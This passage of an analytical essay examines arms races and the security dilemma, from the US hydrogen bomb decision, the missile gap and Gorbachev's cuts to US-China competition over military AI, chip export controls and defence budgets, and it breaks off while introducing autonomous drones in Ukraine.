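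Telling Stalin about the bomb earlier might not have helped much. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans to approach Stalin before they used the bomb, hoping that the common danger would lead to cooperation. The historian David Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his research, but came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. He still thinks a frank statement might have made relations less hostile.

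### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 alarmed Americans who already had reasons to worry. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York cites the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade, both in 1948, and the communist capture of Peking early in 1949. After the test, some scientists and officials wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in heavy hydrogen.

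In October 1949 the US government asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, unanimously advised against an all-out programme, although its members gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. They expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as the existing ones, with no limit on its size except the difficulty of delivering it. Six of them warned that it might become a "weapon of genocide". The committee still supported other nuclear arms, and recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and making more atomic weapons available for the battlefield.

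The committee considered that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. The majority replied that an American programme would not deter the Soviets, and that if they ever used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, in a separate opinion, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought that outsiders could probably detect a test even without inspections.

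In the game of arming and restraint, the committee was arguing that holding back alone would not be so bad, so even a modest chance of Soviet restraint could justify American restraint. But most of President Truman's advisers thought there was almost no chance of Soviet restraint. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior officials who had studied the question. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said that this left him no choice. The meeting took about seven minutes, and he announced the programme that day.

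Truman's motive for pursuing the hydrogen bomb was mainly security, though the debate over it had leaked and Congress was pressing him. His critics doubted that the weapon would make Americans safer. The Federation of American Scientists warned that no city in the world was a better target for it than New York.

Soviet records partly support both Truman and the committee. Two groups of Soviet scientists had been studying hydrogen bombs since 1948, and a conference in the summer of 1949 recommended going further. Beria, busy with the atomic bomb, did not act on the recommendation until Truman's announcement. He then asked for draft decrees at once, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Beria wrote in a covering letter that the Soviet Union needed the weapon because the Americans would have it. Truman's decision therefore hurried Soviet work that had already begun. The physicist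 Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet design, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity and gone ahead anyway.

York thought the committee had been basically correct, and the test dates partly support him. The United States set off a ten-megaton device in November 1952, while the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until November 1955, with a yield of 1.6 megatons. The Americans probably had time to wait and see, but Truman could not have known that, and by 1950 few people in Washington were willing to take the risk.

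### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would build. They had little direct evidence, so they relied heavily on what Soviet factories could probably produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The table gives the agencies' main estimates of how many missiles would be ready in 1961.

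| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Up to 500, or by 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later knowledge | About 4 |

American U-2 spy planes had found few signs of Soviet missile bases, but they had covered only part of the country, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August the Americans recovered their first satellite photographs, and a year later analysts could count Soviet missiles with some confidence. The missile gap was in favour of the United States, which by then had several dozen intercontinental missiles, as well as missiles on submarines and hundreds of long-range bombers.

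A government that sincerely expects 500 enemy missiles has a security motive for arming, even if its rival has only four. Some of the people who spread the belief in a large Soviet missile force also stood to gain from it. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960.

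The Americans kept building missiles after they had stopped believing in the missile gap. By 1967 they had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titans and 656 missiles on submarines. Some White House advisers had thought that a few hundred Minutemen would be enough. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, reportedly told the president that 950 was the smallest number Congress would approve. The Americans still had reason to fear the Soviet Union, which was hostile and building missiles of its own, but fear of a Soviet lead can't explain why the United States wanted such a large lead itself.

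Khrushchev's bluff left the Soviet Union worse off, because it helped to provoke a real American build-up. In 1962 he tried to improve his position by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, but had to withdraw them. After the crisis, Soviet leaders decided to match the Americans in the number of missiles. According to Holloway, they did so because they thought the United States would never treat them as equals unless they had as many or slightly more, not because they needed the extra missiles for particular targets. Wilhelm II's Germany had wanted battleships for much the same reason.

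Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, a study for the National War College, tried to date the race by looking for periods of at least three years in which one side's armaments grew by 5 per cent or more a year and the other side responded. He found an intense race from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more missiles and bombers in total than the United States, although it was still behind in technology and warheads. American military spending fell after 1968, but Soviet spending did not. Soviet leaders may have wanted superiority by then, or have been worried about China, which the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969.

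### Laboratories, services and contractors

McNamara's estimate of what Congress would accept had little to do with Soviet missiles. Many critics of the arms race thought this was typical, and that pressures inside each country largely drove the race. In their account, a laboratory shows that a new weapon is possible and asks for money to develop it. One of the armed services adopts it, partly to stop another service from getting the job. Contractors hire people in many towns, whose representatives in Congress defend the programme. If the threat that justified the weapon disappears, all of them have a reason to look for another. President Eisenhower, a former general, warned against the influence of this "military-industrial complex" when he left office in January 1961.

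American officials justified missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In 1972 the two countries agreed by treaty to keep such defences very small, but the United States kept installing the warheads, which also let it cover more targets. The Soviet Union soon deployed its own, so both countries ended up with more warheads aimed at them.

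Gray described a different kind of inertia in the Soviet Union. Its military programmes followed the five-year plans that governed the rest of the economy and were slow to change course. Soviet planners responded to the overall level of American military effort and worked out tactics against particular weapons, but they seldom started a major programme in response to a single American one. Gray therefore criticized Americans who argued against a new missile by predicting a specific Soviet response.

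Domestic pressures explain why governments find programmes hard to stop and why they buy more weapons than they seem to need, but they are less good at explaining when a race speeds up. Despite having a huge arms industry in 1945, the United States cut its military spending drastically, and it began its largest peacetime build-up only after North Korea invaded the South in 1950. Contractors and generals need a threat or an opportunity to persuade the people who pay. Gray, too, thought that geopolitical and ideological hostility drove the rivalry as a whole, while bureaucratic habits shaped the Soviet programmes within it.

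Domestic pressures to arm also make a rival's motives harder to infer. In the earlier calculation, a build-up raised the estimated chance that a rival was greedy from 0.3 to as much as 0.79. If domestic pressures make security seekers arm 80 per cent of the time, a build-up raises the estimate only to about 0.33. A government that knows how domestic pressures shape its own defence budget should probably expect them to shape its rival's too.

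### Missile defence in 1983

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, became known as Star Wars because many of its proposed weapons would have been in space. Reagan disliked having to rely on the threat of retaliation to keep Americans alive. He said he was seeking neither superiority nor political advantage, and he considered a shield obviously defensive.

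Soviet leaders saw the shield as part of a plan to attack. Within days of Reagan's speech proposing it, Yuri Andropov, who then led the country, said the aim was to disarm the Soviet Union in the face of the American nuclear threat. He might have thought so because an imperfect shield would be much more useful to an attacker than to a victim. Suppose the Soviet Union has 8,000 warheads and the shield can stop 1,000. If the Soviets strike first, 7,000 warheads get through. But if the Americans strike first and destroy 7,000 on the ground, the shield can stop the rest. Reagan admitted in the speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive.

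Some Americans were suspicious too. Huntington had written in 1958 that a state with an absolute goal, such as an impenetrable defence, may be hiding from its rivals how much superiority it wants. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, the editors thought he had predicted both Reagan's programme and their own view of the motives behind it. They also asked whether the programme was the frantic effort Huntington expected from a challenged state once its rival caught up. If so, the United States was seeking superiority, but had begun to do so out of alarm at Soviet parity.

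Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviets. When he repeated the offer to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies. The offer was weak evidence of American motives, because a greedy president could have made the same promise and a later president could have broken it. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine the programme to the laboratory and Reagan refused. A few months later, Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on the programme as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles. Sakharov had recently argued that missile defence would never work well enough to justify holding up disarmament.

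### Gorbachev's concessions, 1987–88

In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also dropped the old Soviet demand to count British and French missiles, and he let American inspectors into Soviet bases. In 1988 he began withdrawing the Soviet army from Afghanistan. That December he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men within two years, whatever other countries did. It would disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union.

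Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, treats these steps as costly signals in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He argues that a reassuring gesture has to be the right size. If it is too small, a greedy state will make it to put its rival off guard. If it is too large, even a security seeker will not take the risk. A simple version of the argument uses three values. Let R be what a state gains from better relations, c the safety it gives up by disarming, and g the chances of conquest or coercion it gives up. For a security seeker g is zero, so it disarms if R is greater than c. A greedy state disarms only if R is greater than c + g. The gesture separates the two types when

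c < R < c + g

If R is 5, c is 2 and g is 4, the cut leaves a security seeker better off by 3 and a greedy state worse off by 1. A token cut might improve relations by only 2, while reducing safety by 0.5 and opportunities by 0.5. Both types would then gain by making it, so it would reveal very little.

The tank divisions fit the argument well. Western governments feared a sudden invasion across Germany, and a Soviet government that hoped to invade or intimidate Western Europe would have wanted those divisions more than almost anything else it had. Giving them up reduced the Soviet Union's safety much less than its ability to invade, because its nuclear weapons still protected it. The missile treaty was weaker evidence, because even a greedy state might have accepted it. Soviet leaders kept thousands of other warheads that could reach the same targets, and the treaty removed American missiles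 in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes.

Other scholars, including Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, argue that economic decline left Gorbachev little choice but to retreat. The Soviet economy had almost stopped growing, military spending took perhaps 15 per cent or more of national product, and the price of Soviet oil exports collapsed in 1986. If they are right, a greedy government might have made many of the same cuts because it could no longer afford its ambitions.

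Suppose a Western official initially put the probability that the Soviet Union was greedy at 0.7, and thought a security seeker would make such cuts half the time. If a greedy state would make them only 5 per cent of the time, seeing the cuts lowers that probability to about 0.19. If a greedy state in economic trouble would make them 40 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 0.65. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much of the disagreement depends on what a greedy state would do when short of money.

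Economic weakness helps explain why Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, but it is a weaker explanation of which forces he cut. A poor but greedy government could have saved money elsewhere and kept its best divisions in Germany, or demanded Western cuts in exchange. Leonid Brezhnev's government also faced a slowing economy in the late 1970s, yet it deployed new missiles and invaded Afghanistan. But the decline was worse by 1988, and tank armies are expensive, so saving money may still have been a major reason for the cuts Gorbachev chose.

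Western governments were divided about Gorbachev. Reagan said in Moscow in 1988 that he no longer regarded the Soviet Union as an evil empire, but early in 1989 several of George Bush's advisers still worried that Gorbachev was trying to lull the West while he rebuilt Soviet strength. Most of the doubters changed their minds later that year, when he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall even though he still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers there.

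## Military AI in the United States and China

Western officials can't check how China's armed forces use AI the way they could check whether Gorbachev's tanks had left East Germany, and Chinese officials have the same difficulty with the Americans. Both militaries use or are testing AI to sort surveillance video, steer drones and ships, plan operations and advise commanders. American officials talk openly about dominance, and in 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Both suggest power as a motive, but officials in both countries also often talk about falling behind.

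### What American officials say they want

The Pentagon has long funded AI research with rivals in mind. In 1963 its research agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for AI research, mainly to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, according to *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2024). In 2014 the Pentagon turned to robotics and AI because it thought China and Russia were catching up in conventional weapons. It again cited this threat in its 2018 AI strategy, warning that Chinese and Russian investments "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages". In 2023 it started Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones, which officials presented as a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

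Each time, the stated aim was to keep a lead. That is a security motive if the country's safety depends on the lead, and Britain had much the same reason for its two-power standard at sea. But a security motive gives the country that is behind little reason to feel reassured.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War (formerly Defense), sent senior officials the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He ordered them to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance", to treat military AI as a race in which speed wins, and to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. He also started seven projects. One looks for new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) for everything from campaign planning to striking targets. A third gives the department's three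 million staff access to leading American models.

Hegseth wrote mostly about extending a lead he believes the United States already has. He used the word "dominance", which one would expect from a state that wants power, but he did not explain what the United States would do with that lead. He also did not name China, at least outside the classified annexes. Without a named rival, the public part of his memo would hardly count as a move in an arms race by Huntington's definition. By contrast, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the year's spending by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

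Some of the strategy is hard to describe as defence. Hegseth wants one project to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure". Pressure can discourage an attack or extract concessions, and the phrase is too vague to tell which he meant. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a paper from INSS at the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes the strategy as deliberately joining military modernization to economic competition and geopolitical influence.

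American politicians express fear too. Vice President J. D. Vance has warned that a pause in AI development for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China). A Lawfare article that quotes him says that members of Congress and companies often invoke the race with China when they argue for light regulation. So the fear is convenient for some of the people who express it, as the missile gap was for the Air Force, though it may still be sincere.

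Hegseth's memo is weak evidence of motive, even though it is an internal document, because the department published it and he must have expected Congress, technology companies and the Chinese to read it. American conduct is a little more informative. The United States is trying to widen a lead it already has, which Huntington thought unusual. But Hegseth considers an AI model out of date within months, whereas a battleship lasted for years. A government that expects to lose its lead has to keep advancing just to hold it, and from outside this looks the same as trying to widen it.

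### Private companies and AlphaGo

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The maximum total of $800 million is less than a thousandth of the American defence budget. The contracts gave the armed forces access to models that the companies had spent far more to develop. Patell and Guest (2026) cite them in *Demonstrating Restraint* as a sign that the government could obtain strategically important AI from firms that remain independent of it.

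Chinese officers had connected American companies with American power long before these contracts. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

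An officer who thinks that command in war has something in common with Go has reason to worry about a machine that nobody can beat at it. The Chinese assumption can still be read as the blindness Jervis described, because DeepMind had not built AlphaGo for the Pentagon. In 2018 protests by Google's employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and Google then promised not to develop AI for weapons. But the assumption has become more accurate with time. Google dropped its promise in February 2025 and took one of the Pentagon's contracts that July. In his memo Hegseth proposed to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were putting into American AI.

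He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, and to avoid models whose makers restrict lawful military applications. If a company banned autonomous targeting, for example, a rival could infer that the American military could not use that company's model for it. Without such bans, the rival knows only that the military may do whatever American law allows.

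### Why AI hides motives

Satellites eventually let American analysts count Soviet missiles. An AI model is a file that an army can copy onto thousands of machines in a night and replace the next month, so the number of models doesn't indicate military strength the way the number of missiles did in 1961. Military spending on AI is also hard to measure. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he points out that a technology with so many uses has no clear place in a defence budget.

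Even a rival with a complete list of the models could learn little about their purpose. A program that finds flaws in software helps its owner repair its own networks and break into other people's. One that recognizes ships in satellite pictures can warn of an invasion fleet or guide missiles to the ships defending a coast. No AI software is as plainly defensive as a fort or a fixed gun, and a civilian company may have written the software for an unrelated purpose.

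Almost every state that can afford military AI also has a reason to want it, and this makes adoption poor evidence of greed. Take the earlier starting estimate of a 0.3 chance that a rival is greedy. If 95 per cent of greedy states adopted military AI and 90 per cent of security seekers did, then seeing a rival adopt it would give

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31

An observer would have learned almost nothing from the purchase. These percentages are illustrative, but the true ones are probably close together.

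AI also makes military strength harder to judge, which worsens the competition. Shkurti Özdemir argues that because neither country can measure the other's progress, each has to assume the worst. In Fearon's model, poor monitoring of this kind leads to larger arsenals.

Some of the rival's effort is still visible. Anyone can test the models that companies sell to the public, though this gives little idea of how well an army has fitted them into its operations. Observers can estimate a drone's range and payload. Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a great deal of power, and their chips come from a few factories. The main US measure against Chinese AI targets those chips.

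### The chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. It tightened the restrictions a year later, after the American chip designer Nvidia made slower versions of its chips that the rules narrowly did not cover, and again in 2024.

American officials defended the controls as a way to deny weapons to a rival that the United States might one day have to fight. They said China would use the chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to improve its autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Chinese government encourages its armed forces to draw on civilian firms, a policy it calls military-civil fusion, so the armed forces might end up using a chip sold to a company. On this view, no state is obliged to arm its rival, and refusing to sell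 chips does not threaten anyone's territory.

The other reading is that the United States wanted to hold China back. Three weeks before the controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". The rules also affected Chinese companies with no ties to the military, and so stood to harm China even if it wanted only to grow richer. In March 2023 the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, accused the United States and its partners of containing, encircling and suppressing his country.

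Both readings fit the original rules, because the chips that train a military model can also train a medical one. A government worried only about weapons might have named a change in Chinese conduct, or a form of inspection, that would end the controls. American officials did not, which fits the wish for a lasting lead somewhat better. But they may have thought inspection was hopeless, since it is hard to check what a chip is calculating once it is in someone else's building.

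Neither security nor power explains President Trump's decisions on chip exports to China in 2025 well. In April he stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules, but in the summer he allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent. A government would be unlikely to allow such sales for a share of the revenue if it thought the chips would arm an enemy, or if it wanted the largest possible lead. Trump's officials argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would be another kind of lead. Chinese regulators seem to have feared this dependence, since they discouraged companies from buying the H20.

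The chip controls resemble the 1941 oil embargo against Japan, although chips aren't used up as oil is. Chinese companies could keep using the chips they had, rent others abroad, buy smuggled ones or turn to Chinese manufacturers, so their government faced no eighteen-month deadline like Japan's. But like the embargo, the controls can affect two quantities in Mueller's comparison of war and peace. They lower p, China's chance of winning a future war, if they slow its armed forces, and S, the value it puts on peace, if they slow its economy. China had been trying to make its own advanced chips for years before 2022 and has tried much harder since. Any effect on p may therefore fade sooner than China's resentment of the controls.

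### China's plans and purchases

The Chinese government published its AI plan in July 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. It wanted to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns industry and public services, but it also calls for AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment. It expresses both the power motive and the security motive, describing AI as a chance to seize the initiative in international competition and as a means of protecting national security.

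Chinese strategists divide modern war into three stages: armies first acquired machines, then linked them with information networks, and will in future fight "intelligentised" war, in which AI takes over much of the work of finding targets, choosing plans and controlling unmanned weapons. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said this kind of war was approaching and warned of "technology surprise" and a growing gap between its forces and the most advanced ones. Officers have other reasons to worry, since China last fought a major war in 1979 and its military press has complained for years about commanders who cannot judge a situation or make a decision.

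The Pentagon has described a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in the American military's networks so that Chinese forces can strike them. China would need this ability just as much if it feared an American attack as if it meant to take Taiwan while the Americans tried to stop it.

Chinese purchases give a more concrete picture of military AI than doctrine does. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 AI-related contracts among about 66,000 procurement contracts from 2020. Many were for intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles and predicting when equipment would need repair. The researchers estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In a later study, the centre collected nearly 3,000 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found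 that many of the winners were not traditional arms makers. The purchases in both studies would suit almost any modern military, but the studies miss whatever China's military buys in secret, presumably including its most sensitive weapons.

A country's intentions are easier to infer from older kinds of equipment than from AI. In early 2025, photographs showed Chinese barges with long folding bridges that can land vehicles where there is no harbour. These barges are of little use for defending a country's own coast, so they are good evidence that China wants to be able to land an army on Taiwan. But China has never concealed that it might use force there.

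Neither country has had to respond to a serious offer to limit military AI, and their talks with each other provide little evidence of whether either is motivated by power or security. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few planned weapons would have qualified. A greedy state could have taken that position and given up almost nothing. The United States opposed any new treaty. In the earlier cases, the strongest evidence of motive was how a state behaved after a threat had gone. That evidence isn't available for either country, because each still regards the other as a threat.

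### Scharre's case against an arms race

Hegseth wrote of "the AI arms race" as an established fact. In 2018 Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defense, thought there might be one but that the United States was not yet in it. Scharre argued in 2021 that it did not exist. He relied on the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by competition between them rather than by domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25 per cent.

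According to Scharre, the United States and China have roughly comparable capabilities and plan their policies with each other in mind, so they arguably meet all of Wallace's conditions except the one on spending. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. When Rodriguez interviewed him in December 2025, Scharre still put AI's share at only about 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

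Newer budgets make the answer less clear. In the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, Hurst, the acting chief financial officer, announced a $1.5 trillion request for 2027, up 42 per cent. But $350 billion of this depends on a special budget procedure. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reports that the House defence committee left that money out of its bill in May 2026 and that members of both parties doubted the procedure. The table compares the request with Wallace's thresholds. The Chinese average comes from Shkurti Özdemir's figure of 110 per cent growth between 2008 and 2022.

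| Military spending | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Normal growth, according to Wallace | 4–5% |
| Arms race, according to Wallace | more than 10% |
| China, average for 2008–2022 | about 5.4% |
| China, official budget, 2023–2025 | 7.2% |
| United States, full request for 2027 | 42% |
| United States, request without the $350 billion | about 9% |

The American figures and the official Chinese ones are not adjusted for inflation. American spending would easily pass Wallace's threshold if Congress granted the whole request, but would fall just short without the extra money. Chinese spending has grown steadily, at a rate only a little above what Wallace considered normal. Wallace's definition of an arms race requires fast growth on both sides, so even the full request would not by itself meet it.

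Much of the American increase also has little to do with AI. The largest item in the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* is $113 billion for the defence industry. The Senate committee attributed the increase to low munitions stocks, which American operations in 2026 had exposed. It also noted that defence would still take only 3.22 per cent of national product, well below the Cold War average.

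Spending on autonomous weapons is the exception. Late in 2025 the Pentagon created a group for autonomous warfare to replace Replicator. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* puts the group's budget at $225 million. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, over 240 times as much. That would be 3.6 per cent of the full request, though much of it would buy drones rather than the software that flies them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that most of the money would come through the same uncertain procedure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into regular funding, but that sum covers all kinds of weapons.

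A technology's small share of the budget is weak evidence that it matters little. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, also roughly 0.7 per cent of US spending on the Second World War. Besides, private companies pay for most AI development. Scharre argued that most of their investment isn't in weapons, so counting it would make "arms race" even less suitable as a name. That is a fair point about the name, but if an army can adopt a commercial model within 30 days, it can use far more AI than its own spending suggests.

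Scharre still saw risks in the competition, which he called a security dilemma. His main example is speed. If one side lets machines make decisions that people used to make, it may react faster, and the other side will feel compelled to do the same. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines decided faster than people could, even if they decided badly. Both sides could end up with no advantage and less control over a war. Stock markets have already had "flash crashes", in which automated trading drove prices down before anyone could react. Regulators introduced automatic halts in trading, which no regulator could impose on a war.

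His other worry was that governments that believed they were in a race would skip safety tests. He cited the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which caused a crash that killed 19 people in 2000. Hegseth's memo partly supports this worry. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the problem of making AI do what its users intend. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. House members, however, have proposed a programme for reporting AI accidents in the department.

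Shkurti Özdemir also rejects the term "arms race", but for different reasons. She draws on the political scientist Barry Buzan, who considered it normal for states to improve their weapons as technology advances and called the whole range of such behaviour the arms dynamic. At one end, states merely maintain the military status quo, and at the other they race with an intensity that could lead to war. Arms competition lies in between. She places the United States and China there because neither wants a direct war, at least in the short term.

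Buzan offered three explanations of why states arm. They may be responding to each other, responding to pressure from their own industries and politics, or keeping up with technology that is advancing anyway. Shkurti Özdemir finds all three at work but considers technology the main force. If she is right, much of the build-up reveals neither greed nor a particular fear, because both countries would be adopting AI even if they got on well. This fits the wide range of ordinary uses in the Chinese contracts. It fits less well with Replicator, which the Americans designed in response to the size of China's forces, or with the chip controls, since advancing technology doesn't explain why a government would try to stop another country from having AI. Shkurti Özdemir also denies that there is a race, on the grounds that neither country wants a direct war, but the same reasoning would apply to much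 of the Cold War, when the superpowers didn't want one either.

### A greedy or an insecure China

Glaser examined Chinese and Russian motives in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Fear Factor: How to Know When You're in a Security Dilemma*. He thinks these main rivals of the United States are probably greedy as well as insecure, and that analysts go wrong by treating them as only one or the other.

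The case that China is greedy begins with its existing security. Glaser points out that the Pacific makes it virtually impossible for China or the United States to invade the other, and that both can build nuclear forces that would survive an attack. If China wanted only to protect its mainland, it would have little need to compete so hard. Yet it has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea and claims the right to take Taiwan by force, although the People's Republic has never governed the island. Its military spending has grown as it has become safer, much as Germany built its fleet while it felt secure on land. NIPP, a hawkish American think tank, complains that Washington has been far too slow to recognize China's "revisionist intentions". It thinks the American government's 2025 AI plan shows the same weakness, because the plan mentions China only twice and doesn't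 discuss China's political aims.

Those who think insecurity motivates China point to the American forces in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, and to China's dependence on sea routes that the American navy could close. When President Obama moved more forces to Asia, Chinese leaders thought the Americans already had enough there for their stated purposes, so they took the move as hostile. Glaser uses this as an example of a state mistaking another's caution for greed. Chinese leaders also regard Taiwan as part of their country, so they see preventing its independence as defending their own territory.

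Much of the argument therefore depends on whether Taiwan counts as something China has or something it wants. People disagreed similarly about Stalin's hold on Eastern Europe, but Stalin already controlled the countries he meant to keep. China would have to conquer Taiwan, probably against the wishes of most people there, which is a gain by any ordinary standard. If the leaders who ordered an attack sincerely believed the island was already Chinese, the attack would feel defensive to them, but it would be no less dangerous for the Taiwanese.

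Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, object to calling the Taiwan dispute a security dilemma, because that term describes the trouble a defensive-minded state causes. They were answering three scholars who wanted Washington and Taipei to do more to assure Beijing of their intentions. They agreed that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats, and they supported both stronger Taiwanese defences and more dialogue across the strait. Glaser largely accepts their point about the term. Strictly speaking, he considers Taiwan a dispute over the political status quo, which a security dilemma makes worse. Liff and Ikenberry, in *Racing toward Tragedy*, had likewise found both territorial conflicts and mutual fear behind the military competition in Asia, though they thought that people overstated the danger of war and that governments could reduce the fear.

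The dispute over Taiwan also limits the benefit of solving the problem of ambiguous weapons. Suppose the United States and Taiwan could prove that their AI-guided drones could sink an invasion fleet and do nothing else. The drones would be purely defensive, the kind of weapon that Jervis thought would reassure a security seeker. But Glaser argues that China would still feel threatened, because such weapons reduce its ability to coerce or invade the island and might encourage the Taiwanese to declare independence. More transparency about AI could calm Chinese fears of an attack on the mainland, but it could not resolve the dispute over who should govern Taiwan.

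Glaser concludes that the United States has only bad options on Taiwan. It can strengthen its commitment to the island and risk a major war, or end the commitment and perhaps invite an invasion. Glaser (2015), in *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain*, had earlier proposed that the United States stop promising to defend Taiwan in exchange for China settling its maritime disputes peacefully and accepting a lasting American military presence in East Asia. The offer would partly test China's motives, since a China with wider ambitions would be more reluctant to accept those terms. But such a China could agree, take Taiwan, and break its other promises later, when the United States would have no concession left to withhold.

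## Autonomous drones in Ukraine and the states that follow

Russia and Ukraine use AI weapons against each other every day, which the United States and China have never done. Huntington's definition of an arms race covers only peacetime, so Russia and Ukraine's competition in drones doesn't strictly count as one. The case still helps separate the motive for a war from the motive for a weapon. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Ukraine is fighting to survive as a state, yet both armies made their drones more autonomous for much the same reason.

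### The last 500 metres

Most drones at the front are small, cheap aircraft that carry explosives. Pilots steer them by the view from an onboard camera, so soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones. The picture and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, and a jammer can cut the link. The link is hardest to protect at the end of the flight, because the target may carry its own jammer and trees and hills block the signal as the drone descends. According to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, jamming is one of the main reasons engineers have made weapons more autonomous.

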